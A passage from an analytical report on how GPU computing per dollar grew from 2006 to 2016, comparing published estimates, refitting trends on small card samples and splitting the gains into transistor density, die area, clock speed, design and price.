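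The same gap can appear without any catching up. Suppose the expensive card goes from 2 to 4 to 8, so that both types double every 4 years. Suppose also that the sample has one good-value card and three expensive ones in year 0, two of each in year 4, and three good-value cards and one expensive one in year 8. The regression on all cards again gives 2.7 years, because the share of good-value cards rises. This can happen in a real data set if, for example, its compilers found prices for more cheap cards in later years.

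The argument for the frontier is that a buyer who wants the most arithmetic for a fixed budget would choose a card on it, and has no reason to care how quickly the other cards improved. A regression on all cards also gives a card that sold a few thousand units the same weight as one that sold millions. The frontier doesn't perfectly describe a large buyer's choice, because every card needs a slot in a computer and faster cards need fewer slots for the same amount of arithmetic, but it is closer than the average card.

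The argument against using the frontier is that it rests on a handful of cards, and that taking the best value at each date selects errors as well as bargains. If a card's price is entered at half its true value, a regression on 400 cards changes very little, but on the frontier the error can set a false record that stands for years. Epoch AI raised the problem of small samples with AI Impacts' series for FP16 multiply-adds, which includes tensor cores. It counted only nine data points in that series, too few for much confidence in a slope. But Epoch AI's own frontier sample, which has 57 cards, also improved more slowly than its full sample, so the difference between the two is not just due to having too few points.

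A frontier also has to include the cards that were the best value at the time. *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* (Ponce, 2026) draws its frontier as a running maximum through the 51 GPUs in the Our World in Data series. It rises about 100-fold from the GTX 280 in June 2008 to a Radeon card in December 2022, doubling every 2.2 years. The series leaves out most gaming cards, including the HD 4850, which went on sale nine days after the GTX 280 with more than five times its FLOP/s per dollar. Starting from the HD 4850 cuts the rise to about 19-fold and lengthens the doubling time to 3.4 years.

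### What the studies did

AI Impacts estimated its range for 2017, a tenfold improvement every 10 to 16 years, by eye rather than by regression. The group plotted peak speeds and launch prices, mostly from Wikipedia, for NVIDIA and AMD cards and Intel's Xeon Phi processors. It judged from the plot that the best value had improved by somewhere between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten. The AI Impacts figure of 12 years for PassMark scores comes from a fitted exponential, so the agreement between the two estimates depends partly on a rough reading of a chart.

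The 2020 study, by Asya Bergal, was more careful. It fitted an exponential to the lowest cost per FLOP/s so far, taken at ten-day intervals. AI Impacts excluded launch-price data from before late 2007 because it attributed the steep early fall to missing cards. To check the end of the series, the group offered $20 on Facebook to anyone who could find a card cheaper per FLOP/s than its 2017 record. Nobody had claimed the money two months later.

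The study's 95 percent interval for street prices, 16.3 to 18.1 years for a tenfold improvement, is probably too narrow. One card can hold the record for many months, so consecutive ten-day values are often almost the same observation. Resampling them as if they were independent treats a few cards as hundreds of data points.

In 2018, Median Group, another research group, estimated a much faster doubling time of 1.5 years, or growth of 59 percent a year, using data on 223 NVIDIA and AMD cards. Epoch AI later found errors in the estimate, and Median Group corrected them, so the original figure should not be used. Median Group's data also included the poorly documented cards from before 2006. If the listed speeds for those cards were too low, they would have made the trend steeper.

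Epoch AI's 2022 study has the largest sample. It merged Median Group's cards with 413 GPUs from the dataset for *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun et al., 2019). Removing duplicates and pre-2006 cards left 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, released up to 2021. A regression on all 470 gave a doubling time of 2.46 years (95 percent interval 2.24 to 2.72). For the cards with the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52).

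Many GPUs have a known speed but no known price, so a sample of priced cards could be biased. In that study, Epoch AI checked for this by fitting raw FLOP/s for 1,848 GPUs, with or without prices. The trend was nearly the same as for the priced cards, though the priced ones tended to be faster. Epoch AI also discarded the FP16 speeds of 20 GPUs because they were about 60 times lower than the FP32 speeds and looked like mistakes. Those speeds were probably correct, since the GTX 1080 runs FP16 at 1/64 of its FP32 rate, but discarding them doesn't affect the FP32 result.

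The table converts every estimate to the same units.

| Study | Cards | Price | Years | Doubling time (years) | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts (2017) | Best value, read from a chart | Launch | about 2007–2017 | 3.0–4.8 | 15–26% |
| AI Impacts (2017) | Near-best PassMark score per dollar | Street | to early 2017 | 3.7 | 21% |
| AI Impacts (2020) | Best value so far | Launch | 2007–2020 | 3.8 | 20% |
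| AI Impacts (2020) | Near-best value | Street | 2011–2020 | 5.1 | 15% |
| AI Impacts (2020) | Near-best value | Street | 2011–2016 | 4.8 | 15% |
| Median Group (2018), before correction | All | One per card | not stated | 1.5 | 59% |
| Epoch AI (2022) | All | One per card | 2006–2021 | 2.5 | 33% |
| Epoch AI (2022) | Best of each month | One per card | 2006–2021 | 3.0 | 26% |

Leaving out Median Group's original figure, growth runs from about 15 to 33 percent a year.

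Anyone copying estimates from one study's summary of another should recalculate them. Epoch AI's comparison table gives Bergal's FP32 result as a tenfold improvement in 14.7 years, which matches neither her 17 years for street prices nor her 12.5 for launch prices. The figure seems to come from treating a 17 percent annual fall in cost as 17 percent annual growth in performance per dollar, since ln 10 / ln 1.17 = 14.7. The correct conversion gives 12.4 years. Her other launch-price results, annual cost falls of 26 percent for FP16 and 46 percent for FP16 multiply-adds, confirm this explanation, because the same misreading gives the 10.0 and 6.1 years in Epoch AI's table.

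Other estimates give doubling times of 1.6 or 1.7 years. They mostly come from older studies of ordinary processors, such as William Nordhaus's 2001 study, and cover earlier decades.

### Where the spread comes from

Published estimates differ partly because they select cards differently. Epoch AI's two results give the cleanest comparison because they use the same prices and years. Growth falls from 33 percent a year for all cards to 26 percent for the best card of each month. AI Impacts' launch-price frontier grows more slowly still, at 20 percent a year, and counts a card only if it is better value than every earlier one. Epoch AI's 57 monthly winners probably include many cards that were worse value than one already on sale. The Epoch AI and AI Impacts samples also contain different cards, so the stricter rule may not explain the whole gap between 26 and 20 percent.

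Epoch AI's data run five years past 2016, but the extra years seem to matter little for raw speed. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.3 years for GPU FLOP/s up to 2021, and it cites a 2017 paper by Su and colleagues that found 2.4 years for 2006 to 2017. The effect of the extra years on FLOP/s per dollar is harder to judge. AI Impacts found no improvement in the best FLOP/s per dollar at launch prices between 2017 and early 2020, which lowers its trend for 2007 to 2020.

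**Price type.** The discounts at the start of the street-price series may be large enough to explain its slower growth. Its first record holder, in March 2011, was the Radeon HD 5850, which had launched at $259 and was selling for about $185. The best street price per FLOP/s was then about a quarter below the best launch price. If the two series had converged by 2020, this initial gap alone would lengthen the time for a tenfold improvement, based on launch prices for 2011–2019, from 13.5 years to roughly 17. The estimate also depends on the source of the street prices. AI Impacts' second, less reliable set alone gave 12 years for a tenfold improvement, and the two sets combined gave 16.

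AI Impacts expressed its 2020 results in 2019 dollars, while Epoch AI's 2022 study mentions no inflation adjustment. If the 2022 study used unadjusted prices, correcting them would raise its estimate, already the higher of the two, by about two percentage points and widen the disagreement. Epoch AI's 2023 study did adjust for inflation and found a doubling time of 2.5 years for general-purpose GPUs, so the correction does not seem to have changed the result much.

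### Refit the trend on 2006 to 2016

None of the price-performance regressions covers exactly 2006 to 2016. Epoch AI published the code for its 2022 study but could not publish the data. The Our World in Data series is public, but it starts too late and omits too many gaming cards. AI Impacts' spreadsheets are the best public starting point for a large refit.

With a long data set, the early rate can be estimated without discarding the later cards. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, did this for ordinary processors with a spline, which is a line whose slope can change at set dates. A version for GPUs with one break, at the start of 2017, is:

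ln(FLOP/s per dollar) = *a* + *β*₁*t* + *β*₂*D*

Here *D* is zero before 2017 and counts the years since then. The growth rate is *β*₁ before the break and *β*₁ + *β*₂ after it. Because the two lines have to meet at the break, cards from 2018 still have some influence on the earlier slope. A separate fit on 2006–2016 is a sensible check. It is better to choose the break before looking at the results. Coyle and Hampton set theirs at 2005 and 2015. They chose 2005 because the power savings from shrinking transistors had ended around 2004, and they kept both dates in every regression so that the results were comparable.

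*Every graphics card, year by year*, a public list from Sheets.works, gives launch dates, prices and FP32 speeds for twelve cards from the period. Fitting a trend to the published figures gives a price-performance doubling time of 2.6 years. However, the list calculates speeds inconsistently. It includes the extra multiply for the GTX 280 but not for the 8800 GTX, and it uses base clocks for the GTX 680 and GTX 980 Ti but the boost clock for the GTX 1080. Correcting these entries changes the doubling time to 2.5 years.

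Four of its cards are missing from the launch-price table: the Radeon HD 4870 and the GeForce GTX 480, GTX 560 Ti and GTX 1060 (6 GB). Adding those four, along with the HD 3850, HD 4770 and R9 280X, brings the sample to nineteen cards. The results below use launch prices that are not adjusted for inflation. The frontier rows use the best value so far in the sample on each January 1 and July 1.

| Sample | Annual growth | Doubling time (years) | 95% interval (years) |
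|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve cards in the launch-price table | 34% | 2.4 | 1.7–3.9 |
| Nineteen cards | 30% | 2.7 | 2.0–4.0 |
| Nineteen cards without the 8800 GTX | 25% | 3.1 | 2.3–4.9 |
| Frontier, January 2007 to July 2016 | 32% | 2.5 | – |
| Frontier, January 2008 to July 2016 | 19% | 4.1 | – |
| Frontier, January 2008 to January 2016 | 16% | 4.6 | – |

The 8800 GTX has a surprisingly large effect on the growth estimates. Removing it lowers growth across all cards from 30 to 25 percent. It is the only card on the frontier for most of 2007, and starting the frontier in 2008 instead lowers growth from 32 to 19 percent. The 8800 GTX was the expensive first card of a new design, so it is unlikely to have been the best value for long. AI Impacts suspected the same of its own earliest card and left it out. The frontier from 2008 is therefore more believable, and its 19 percent growth is close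 to AI Impacts' 20 percent. Adjusting for inflation would add one to two percentage points.

The frontier rows have no intervals because each is based on very few cards. From January 2008 to July 2016 there are eighteen dates but only five record-holding cards. The standard formula would give an interval of 3.1 to 5.9 years for the doubling time. Recording the same five cards every ten days would shrink that interval to about 3.8 to 4.4 years without adding any information.

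Nineteen cards are too few to settle the rate, and missing cards affect the frontier most. For example, the HD 4770 holds the record in this sample from April 2009 until the R9 280X of 2013, and a larger sample would probably include a better card in between. But the refit can test whether the rates from longer windows also fit 2006–2016, and they do, both for all cards (30 percent here, 33 percent in Epoch AI's data) and for the frontier.

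### The flat stretch from 2009 to 2011

AI Impacts found that the best FLOP/s per dollar at launch prices did not improve between early 2009 and 2011. The nineteen cards in the sample show the same pause. Their best figure rose from 2.4 billion FLOP/s per dollar with the HD 3850 in November 2007 to 8.8 billion with the HD 4770 in April 2009, doubling every nine months. No card in the sample improved on that over the next two years.

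Accurate data from short periods can produce very different trends. In April 2009, someone extrapolating from the previous 17 months would have predicted more than a thousandfold improvement in eight years, but someone looking only at the next two years would have concluded that progress had stopped. AI Impacts mentions this pause because its series was flat again from 2017 to early 2020, and it declined to treat the second pause as proof of a lasting slowdown.

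A window for the frontier should include several rounds of new cards and should not begin or end on a jump. Even eight years is barely enough. In the refit, moving the end date from January to July 2016 adds the RX 480 and raises estimated annual growth from 16 to 19 percent. One test is to move each end of the window by six months and refit. If the growth rate changes by more than a few percentage points, the analysis should report all the results instead of the most convenient one.

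### A range for the period

A reasonable range for growth in GPU computing per dollar from 2006 to 2016 is 20 to 30 percent a year, using inflation-adjusted launch prices, with 25 percent as the best estimate. At those rates, computing per dollar doubles every 3.8 to 2.6 years, or every 3.1 years at the best estimate. Over ten years, it grows by a factor of 6 to 14, or about 9 at the best estimate.

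The lower end is the growth rate of the strict frontier, on which AI Impacts' data and the small refit agree. The upper end is roughly the growth rate across all cards in the refit. Epoch AI's monthly frontier, at 26 percent, falls between them. So does Ajeya Cotra's estimate, which Epoch AI quotes from her 2020 draft report, of a doubling time of about 3 to 4 years between 2008 and 2018.

The street-price estimate of 15 percent supports a lower figure, and it is the only price-performance regression in the table that stops at the end of 2016. But it starts late and its price data have limitations, so it is better treated as evidence that growth might have been below 20 percent than as the central estimate.

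Epoch AI recommended a higher rate of 32 percent a year, a doubling time of about 2.5 years, and considered a doubling time above 3 years implausible. That rate fairly describes the average card. For the frontier, though, Epoch AI's own 95 percent interval extends to a doubling time of 3.5 years, so its data do not rule out 22 percent a year. The middle figure of 25 percent is above the strict frontier's 20 percent to allow for the overstated peak speeds of AMD's early cards.

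Programs limited by memory gained less than any of these rates imply. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that the memory bandwidth of general-purpose GPUs doubled every 3.6 years, or 21 percent a year, while peak FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years. Those figures are per card and run to 2021, but they support using the lower half of the range for programs that spend most of their time moving data.

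## Separate the sources of the gain

Past growth is a good guide to future growth only if its causes can recur. Between 2006 and 2016, GPU makers raised FLOP/s per dollar with smaller transistors, bigger dies, faster clocks, better designs and lower prices for the same silicon. Factories could keep shrinking transistors for many years, but GPU makers can't repeat a price cut that came from giving up profit margin.

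### Write price-performance as a product

A card's FLOP/s per dollar is the product of four physical factors, divided by its price:

**FLOP/s per dollar = transistors per mm² × die area × operations per cycle per transistor × clock speed ÷ price**

The table of twelve cards has all the data needed to separate the sources of the gain. Dividing peak speed by clock speed gives operations per cycle. The 8800 GTX has 681 million transistors on 484 mm², or 1.41 million per mm², compared with 22.9 million per mm² for the GTX 1080. The 8800 GTX performs 256 operations per cycle, or 0.38 per million transistors, compared with 0.71 for the GTX 1080.

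Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so a factor's share of the gain is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. Transistor density rose by a factor of 16.3 and FLOP/s per dollar by 25.7, so density's share is 2.79 / 3.25, or 86 percent. A factor that fell has a negative share. Shares in the table may not add to 100 percent because of rounding.

| Factor | 8800 GTX to GTX 1080 | Share | HD 4850 to RX 480 | Share |
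|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | × 16.3 | 86% | × 6.58 | 107% |
| Die area | × 0.65 | −13% | × 0.91 | −6% |
| Operations per cycle per transistor | × 1.89 | 20% | × 0.48 | −41% |
| Clock speed | × 1.28 | 8% | × 2.03 | 40% |
| Price | unchanged | 0% | unchanged | 0% |
| FLOP/s per dollar | × 25.7 | 100% | × 5.83 | 100% |

Density is by far the largest factor for both makers. The other factors are easier to understand in pairs.

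Clock speed and operations per transistor partly reflect a choice between a few fast cores and many slow ones. NVIDIA ran the 8800 GTX's cores at more than twice the speed of the rest of the chip, while AMD put 800 slow cores in the HD 4850. Multiplying clock speed by operations per transistor gives FLOP/s per transistor, which rose by a factor of 2.4 for NVIDIA and fell by 2 percent for AMD. The AMD figure probably understates AMD's progress because the HD 4850 rarely came close to its peak speed.

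Transistors per dollar, which combines density, die area and price, rose by a factor of 10.6 for the NVIDIA cards (28 percent a year) and 6.0 for the AMD cards (25 percent a year). FLOP/s per dollar grew by 40 percent a year for NVIDIA and 25 percent for AMD. Most of that 15-point gap comes from differences in the growth of FLOP/s per transistor, since growth in transistors per dollar differed by only 3 points.

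The negative share for die area needs some care. A smaller die performs less arithmetic, but it is also cheaper to make. NVIDIA charged $599 for 484 mm² of silicon in 2006 and the same for 314 mm² in 2016, so the price per mm² rose from $1.24 to $1.91. (These are prices of whole cards, which also cover memory, a cooler and everyone's profit.)

Transistor counts are available for nearly all GPUs, so there is no need to estimate density from node names. That common error gives a density increase of (90/16)², or about 32 times, from 90 nm to 16 nm, which is twice the real figure.

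The shares divide up the gain arithmetically but don't show what would have happened if one factor had stayed fixed. Without smaller transistors, for example, NVIDIA could not have fitted 2,560 cores on the GTX 1080's die or run them at 1.7 GHz on 180 watts.

### Compare real speed with what the transistors could deliver

The product above uses peak speed, so it can't show whether games or scientific programs got faster at the same rate. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, used measured speed instead. They estimated how much faster each chip's transistors alone should make it, then compared that estimate with the measured gain.

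Their estimate of a chip's potential draws on datasheets for 1,612 ordinary processors and 1,001 GPUs, and it has three parts:

1. **The number of transistors.** Where a maker doesn't publish the count, a curve fitted to the datasheets supplies it: 4.99 billion × (*A*/*N*²)^0.877, where *A* is the die area in mm² and *N* is the node in nanometres. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the die area adds only 84 percent more transistors.
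2. **The number that can run at once.** Every chip has a power limit, and further curves give the number of transistors that can switch at a given clock speed within it. This matters most for large chips on new nodes. An 800 mm² chip on a 5 nm node could in theory do about 1,000 times the work of a 25 mm² chip on 45 nm, but a limit of 800 watts reduces that to about 300 times.
3. **The speed and energy use of each transistor.** These come from published scaling equations for each node.

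The potential is only meaningful as a ratio between two chips. In a summary for the blog Computer Architecture Today, the two researchers give the example of two chips with the same number of transistors. If one chip's transistors switch twice as fast as the other's, that chip should be twice as fast.

The chip specialization return is the part of a performance gain that this potential does not explain:

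**chip specialization return = ratio of measured speeds ÷ ratio of potentials**

If a new card runs a game 5 times as fast as an old one and has 4 times the potential, the return is 1.25. A return of 1 means the designers got exactly as much out of their transistors as before.

For measured speeds, Fuchs and Wentzlaff used frame rates for 24 popular games from a database of graphics benchmarks. Cards from opposite ends of the period rarely have games in common, so the researchers compared architectures, or generations of chip design. If at least five games had run on both architectures, they compared the two directly and averaged the frame-rate ratios. They compared the remaining pairs indirectly, through other architectures that had games in common with each.

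From the 65 nm to the 16 nm generation, frame rates rose by a factor of 13 to 16, while the average chip specialization return was between 1.0 and 1.6. Pascal, the 16 nm architecture of the GTX 1080, had about the same return as NVIDIA's 65 nm architecture. Even with the highest return, 1.6, and the smallest frame-rate gain, 13, the return accounts for only 18 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

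The results for single games don't rely on the chain of comparisons. Each row below covers more than 20 GPUs released from 2011 to 2017 and gives the change along a fitted curve.

| Test | Frame rate | Specialization return | Return's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crysis 3, 1080p | × 4.15 | 0.95 | −4% |
| Battlefield 4, 1080p | × 4.59 | 1.16 | 10% |
| Battlefield 4, 1440p | × 5.05 | 1.14 | 8% |
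| GTA V, 1080p | × 5.07 | 1.27 | 15% |
| GTA V, 1080p, slowest frames | × 5.91 | 1.44 | 21% |

Frames per joule rose by a factor of 4.7 to 7.5 in the same tests, with a return of 0.99 to 1.47. In most of these games, designers achieved somewhat larger gains than the transistors alone would have produced, but the transistors still account for at least 79 percent of each gain in frame rate.

The first architecture on a new node usually had a lower return than the last one on the old node, and later designs recovered the loss. Comparing the first chip on one node with the last chip on another therefore overstates the importance of design.

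There are several ways in which this method could credit the wrong cause:

- It can hide design work. A GTX 1080 has 20 times as many cores to keep busy as an 8800 GTX, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff acknowledge that even holding the return steady is hard as chips become more complex. A return of 1.0 is compatible with a lot of useful engineering, without which the extra transistors would have achieved less.
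- The clock speed is an input to the potential. If engineers redesign a circuit so that it can run faster on the same node, the method counts the improvement as better transistors.
- The curve for missing transistor counts can be well off for a single chip. It gives about 420 million for the 8800 GTX and 6.0 billion for the GTX 1080, a 14-fold rise, when the real rise was 10.6-fold. Using those estimates in place of the published counts would make the return about a quarter too low.
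- Frame rates depend on more than the GPU. A slow main processor holds back the newest cards and lowers their return, while driver updates written for a particular game raise it.

The last problem doesn't apply in the same way to scientific software, where the evidence points in the same direction. *More Bang for Your Buck* (2019) tested GROMACS, a program that simulates the movements of molecules, on several generations of NVIDIA cards. It reports that from the Tesla K40 through the Quadro M6000 to the Quadro P6000, simulation speed kept pace with peak FP32 speed, at about 1.9 times for both. At least for this program, peak speed was a fair measure of progress up to 2016.

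### Was clock speed the main driver?

Sun and colleagues analyzed data on about 1,900 GPUs and came to a different conclusion. They say rising clock frequency was the most important cause of faster GPUs, and that larger dies and higher power limits also contributed. They report that clocks tripled from around 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz, and that the power of flagship cards rose from about 150 to about 300 watts.

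The factor calculation contradicts this ranking, at least for the whole period. Clock speed accounts for 8 percent of the gain between the two NVIDIA cards and 40 percent between the two AMD cards, in both cases far less than density. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of clock. The 8800 GTX's "core clock" is 575 MHz, a third of the GTX 1080's boost clock, but its arithmetic ran at 1,350 MHz. (Sun and colleagues state that they used only base clocks, but their 1,733 MHz for the GTX 1080 is its boost clock.) Using 575 MHz instead of 1,350 MHz would raise the clock's share for the NVIDIA pair to 34 percent, still less than half the transistor count's share.

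Sun and colleagues also left the number of cores out of their ranking of causes, which they based on charts of clock speed, power and die area over time. They treat transistor density separately, as the main reason that transistor counts kept rising. But most of those transistors went into more cores, so leaving cores out makes clock speed look more important.

Still, they are right about one important step. The next table splits the gain by generation for six NVIDIA cards. The last column is the product of the three factors.

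| Card | Node (nm) | Million transistors per $ | Operations per cycle per million transistors | Clock (GHz) | Billion FLOP/s per $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8800 GTX (2006) | 90 | 1.14 | 0.38 | 1.35 | 0.58 |
| GTX 280 (2008) | 65 | 2.16 | 0.34 | 1.30 | 0.96 |
| GTX 580 (2010) | 40 | 6.01 | 0.34 | 1.54 | 3.17 |
| GTX 680 (2012) | 28 | 7.09 | 0.87 | 1.06 | 6.51 |
| GTX 980 Ti (2015) | 28 | 12.33 | 0.70 | 1.08 | 9.34 |
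| GTX 1080 (2016) | 16 | 12.02 | 0.71 | 1.73 | 14.81 |

From 2006 to 2010, nearly all of the gain came from transistors per dollar. With the GTX 680, NVIDIA stopped running the cores at twice the speed of the rest of the chip and fitted three times as many of them. This multiplied operations per transistor by 2.5 but cut the clock speed by about a third. Between the GTX 980 Ti and the GTX 1080, the clock speed rose by 61 percent, while transistors per dollar and operations per transistor barely changed. Sun and colleagues also found that the biggest jump in clock speed came with Pascal in 2016.

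The causes of the gain changed during the decade, which a single growth rate doesn't show. Transistors per dollar rose more than fivefold in the four years from the 8800 GTX to the GTX 580, or 52 percent a year, but only doubled in the next five and a half years, or 13 percent a year. More than half of the gain in FLOP/s per dollar after 2010 came from more arithmetic per transistor.

Larger dies and higher power limits raise the speed of a single card more than they raise its price-performance. The largest die in the twelve-card table grew from 484 to 601 mm², but buyers generally pay for the extra area. Power rose early, from 155 watts for the 8800 GTX to 236 for the GTX 280 less than two years later. Sun and colleagues report that cards drawing about 300 watts appeared between 2010 and 2012, and that the limits of air and water cooling then slowed the increase.

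### The years on 28 nm

GPU makers normally moved to a new node every two or three years. AMD released the first 28 nm card in December 2011, but AMD and Nvidia then skipped the next node, 20 nm, and stayed on 28 nm until 2016. Those years are the closest thing to an experiment in which GPU makers kept competing but transistors stopped shrinking.

The GTX 680 and the GTX 980 Ti were each among NVIDIA's fastest gaming cards at launch, and they are a little over three years apart. In the order of the formula, the factors are density, die area, operations per transistor, clock and price:

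1.105 × 2.044 × 0.811 × 1.017 ÷ 1.301 = 1.43

FLOP/s per dollar therefore grew by 43 percent, or about 12 percent a year, which is less than half the central estimate for the decade.

The die doubled in area, but peak speed per mm² fell by 9 percent, so the newer card would have had a lower peak speed if the die had stayed the same size. Part of the fall is due to NVIDIA selling the 980 Ti with 256 of its chip's 3,072 cores disabled, and part to transistors used for caches and other circuits that aren't counted in the peak formula. Those circuits can speed up real programs, which may be why Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that returns improved as designers became used to a node.

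Power efficiency does not appear in the formula, but the larger die depended on it. The GTX 680 delivers 16.7 billion FLOP/s per watt and the 980 Ti delivers 24.2 billion. At the GTX 680's efficiency, the 980 Ti would have needed 364 watts, more than nearly any card of its day, instead of 250. Better circuit design on the same node therefore let NVIDIA use twice as much silicon.

The rest of the gain came from a lower price per unit of chip area. Buyers paid $1.70 per mm² for the GTX 680 and $1.08 for the 980 Ti, a fall of 36 percent. But the GTX 680 was unusually expensive for its size, because NVIDIA had put a medium-sized chip into a top-priced card. Its 40 nm predecessor, the GTX 580, had cost $0.96 per mm², so by 2015 the price had mostly returned to its earlier level. It then rose to $1.91 with the GTX 1080, the first card on the next node. At least in NVIDIA's expensive cards, the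 price of chip area seems to start high on a new node and fall as the node ages.

Most of this fall came early. AMD's best FLOP/s per dollar in the twelve-card table rose from 6.9 billion with the HD 7970 to 12.2 billion with the R9 290 less than two years later. The R9 280X is an even clearer case, since it was the HD 7970's chip resold for $299 instead of $550. After November 2013, no 28 nm card in the table improved on the R9 290. The GTX 970 offered 11.9 billion and the 980 Ti offered 9.3 billion. Growth measured on this fixed node was therefore 35 percent a year from the HD 7970 to the R9 290 and zero over the next two and a half years.

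It is hard to say how much of the 2013 price cuts reflected cheaper manufacturing, but better yields and competition between AMD and NVIDIA are more likely causes than written-off equipment. Yield, the share of working chips on each wafer, usually rises as a factory gains experience with a node, and this helps large dies most. Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, explains that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for NVIDIA and many others, writes off equipment in equal parts over five years. After that, the cost of making a wafer drops by more than half, though TSMC keeps some of the saving. Five years from the start of 28 nm production is about 2016, too late to explain the 2013 cuts.

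The comparison is a limited experiment because it covers only one node and two companies, both of which expected smaller transistors within a few years and could plan around them. If they had expected to stay on 28 nm for good, they might have put more effort into getting arithmetic out of each transistor, or spent less on new designs.

### What happened to the cost of a transistor

AMD and NVIDIA stayed on 28 nm partly because the next node offered them little saving. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, splits the cost of a transistor into two parts:

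**cost per transistor = cost per mm² of working silicon × mm² per transistor**

A new node traditionally halved the area per transistor, while the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly, helped by occasional moves to larger wafers. With a new node every three years, the cost of a transistor would fall by 21 percent a year, so a dollar would buy 26 percent more transistors each year. That growth rate is close to the 25 to 28 percent measured above for the two pairs of cards. With a new node every two years, the cost would fall by almost 30 percent a year.

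Transistor density rose by a factor of 1.72 from the 28 nm GTX 980 Ti to the 16 nm GTX 1080. By the identity above, a transistor became cheaper to make only if working silicon cost less than 1.72 times as much per mm² at 16 nm as at 28 nm.

Whether it did is disputed, because factories keep their prices secret. The last industry-wide figures Flamm quotes come from a quality-adjusted price index for wafers from foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. The index fell 16 percent in 2005 but only 8 percent in 2010, and it ends before the first 28 nm GPUs.

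NVIDIA, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom all complained publicly that their costs at foundries were falling more slowly or had stopped falling. In NVIDIA's projections, the saving per transistor almost disappeared at 20 nm. Design & Reuse's *NVIDIA Claims TSMC 20nm will not Scale?* (2012) described these projections as accurate and gave a technical reason for them. At 20 nm, some features are so close together that factories must print them in two steps with separate masks (the stencils for a chip's pattern), which would raise the cost of a set of masks from about $3 million to $5 million or more.

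Other industry sources also put the turning point at 28 nm. Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm* cites the consultancy IBS, which predicted that the cost per logic gate would rise on later nodes, and a Samsung slide showing 28 nm as the node with the lowest cost per transistor. The article's author headed a company developing 3D chips and so had a commercial interest in the argument. But Flamm also quotes Samsung's director of foundry marketing as saying that the cost per transistor had increased at 14 nm, an unusual thing for a supplier to say about its own newer product.

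The main evidence on the other side came from Intel, which told investors in 2015 that its cost per transistor had fallen 19 percent a year at 14 nm, faster than at earlier nodes. But in 2012 Intel had shown costs falling about 30 percent a year up to 2007 and 18 percent a year afterwards. The 2015 presentation showed declines of only 12 to 18 percent a year for the same earlier nodes, which made 14 nm look like an acceleration. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from counting transistors on real chips to a theoretical measure of density. Intel also ran its own factories, so its costs were not the prices that NVIDIA or AMD paid.

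Sources disagree partly because they count different costs. A foundry's figures usually cover processing the wafer, while a chip designer's may also include design work and masks. Flamm cites an estimate that designing an advanced chip cost $170 million at 32/28 nm and $270 million at 16/14 nm. The extra $100 million adds $10 per chip if the design sells ten million units, but $100 if it sells one million. A newer node can therefore make a popular gaming chip cheaper but a specialist chip more expensive.

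Card prices give mixed evidence on whether transistor costs stopped falling. The GTX 980 Ti and the GTX 1080 offered almost the same number of transistors per dollar (12.3 and 12.0 million), as one would expect if costs had stopped falling. But AMD's RX 480 offered 28.6 million, against 15.5 million for the R9 290. Part of that gap may be due to the RX 480 selling at half the price, since cheaper cards generally offer more per dollar. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that transistors per dollar could improve substantially on the new node. NVIDIA may have kept more of the saving as profit than AMD did.

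This evidence makes a real slowdown around 2012 to 2016 likely, but a permanent halt unlikely. *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of specialized chips, estimates that the cost of a transistor fell by nearly half between 16 nm and 7 nm.

Anyone repeating the calculation with wafer prices will probably come across a table from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington. Jones, whose company sells competing estimates, argues that the table's prices are too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm. One reason is that CSET assumed the same ratio of equipment costs to other costs at every node, although an old factory has already written off its equipment. If Jones is right, the table overstates how quickly wafers became more expensive, and a calculation based on it will understate how much transistor costs fell.

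### Which gains could happen again

Density gains can repeat because each new node builds on the density of the last one. They improve price-performance only when the cost per unit of silicon area rises more slowly than density. This condition clearly held for GPUs from 2006 to 2010, but it barely held around 20 nm.

The fall in the price of silicon area as a node ages can also happen again, but it doesn't accumulate, because each new node starts at a high price. Without a new node, the price can fall only until it approaches the cost of production. A projection that extends the price decline of the 28 nm years for a decade would count the same discount several times.

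Clock speed has a little room left to grow. Flamm notes that ordinary processors stopped getting faster clocks around 2004, and that until shortly before he wrote, Intel's fastest chips had reached only about 4 GHz. A GPU that went from the GTX 1080's 1.73 GHz to 4 GHz would gain a factor of 2.3 in total, and it would need much more efficient transistors to stay within its power limit.

Die area has a similar ceiling. Fuchs and Wentzlaff took 815 mm² as the largest GPU die, about a third larger than the 980 Ti's. A buyer gains from a larger die only if its price rises proportionally less than its area. Power limits can rise, and have on later cards, but every increase adds to the electricity bill.

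Design improvements are harder to classify. NVIDIA gained from no longer running its cores at double speed, but it could make that change only once. Fuchs and Wentzlaff argue that the same is true of optimization in general, since a technique that designers have already used can't provide the same gain again. They found larger returns where the task was new. In neural networks running on FPGAs, chips that users can rewire after manufacture, the specialization return rose by a factor of up to 6. Graphics was already a mature task by 2006, which helps explain why its return stayed close to 1. A baseline without AI should therefore not include a large gain from specialized design, unless another new task takes AI's place.

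If only transistors per dollar keep improving, the two pairs of cards suggest growth of 25 to 28 percent a year. NVIDIA's expensive cards after 2010 suggest only 13 percent. The higher figure depends on new nodes arriving about every three years at a price that gaming customers can support. The lower figure may partly reflect NVIDIA's profit margin, in which case it understates the gains from manufacturing.

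## Find out who paid for the gains and how much AI was already present

New nodes and chip designs cost billions of dollars, so projecting the 2006–2016 growth rate forward assumes that somebody will keep paying for them. NVIDIA's accounts are the best starting point for finding out who paid in that decade. The company's fiscal year ends in late January, so its figures for fiscal 2017 mostly cover calendar 2016.

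### NVIDIA's revenue and research spending

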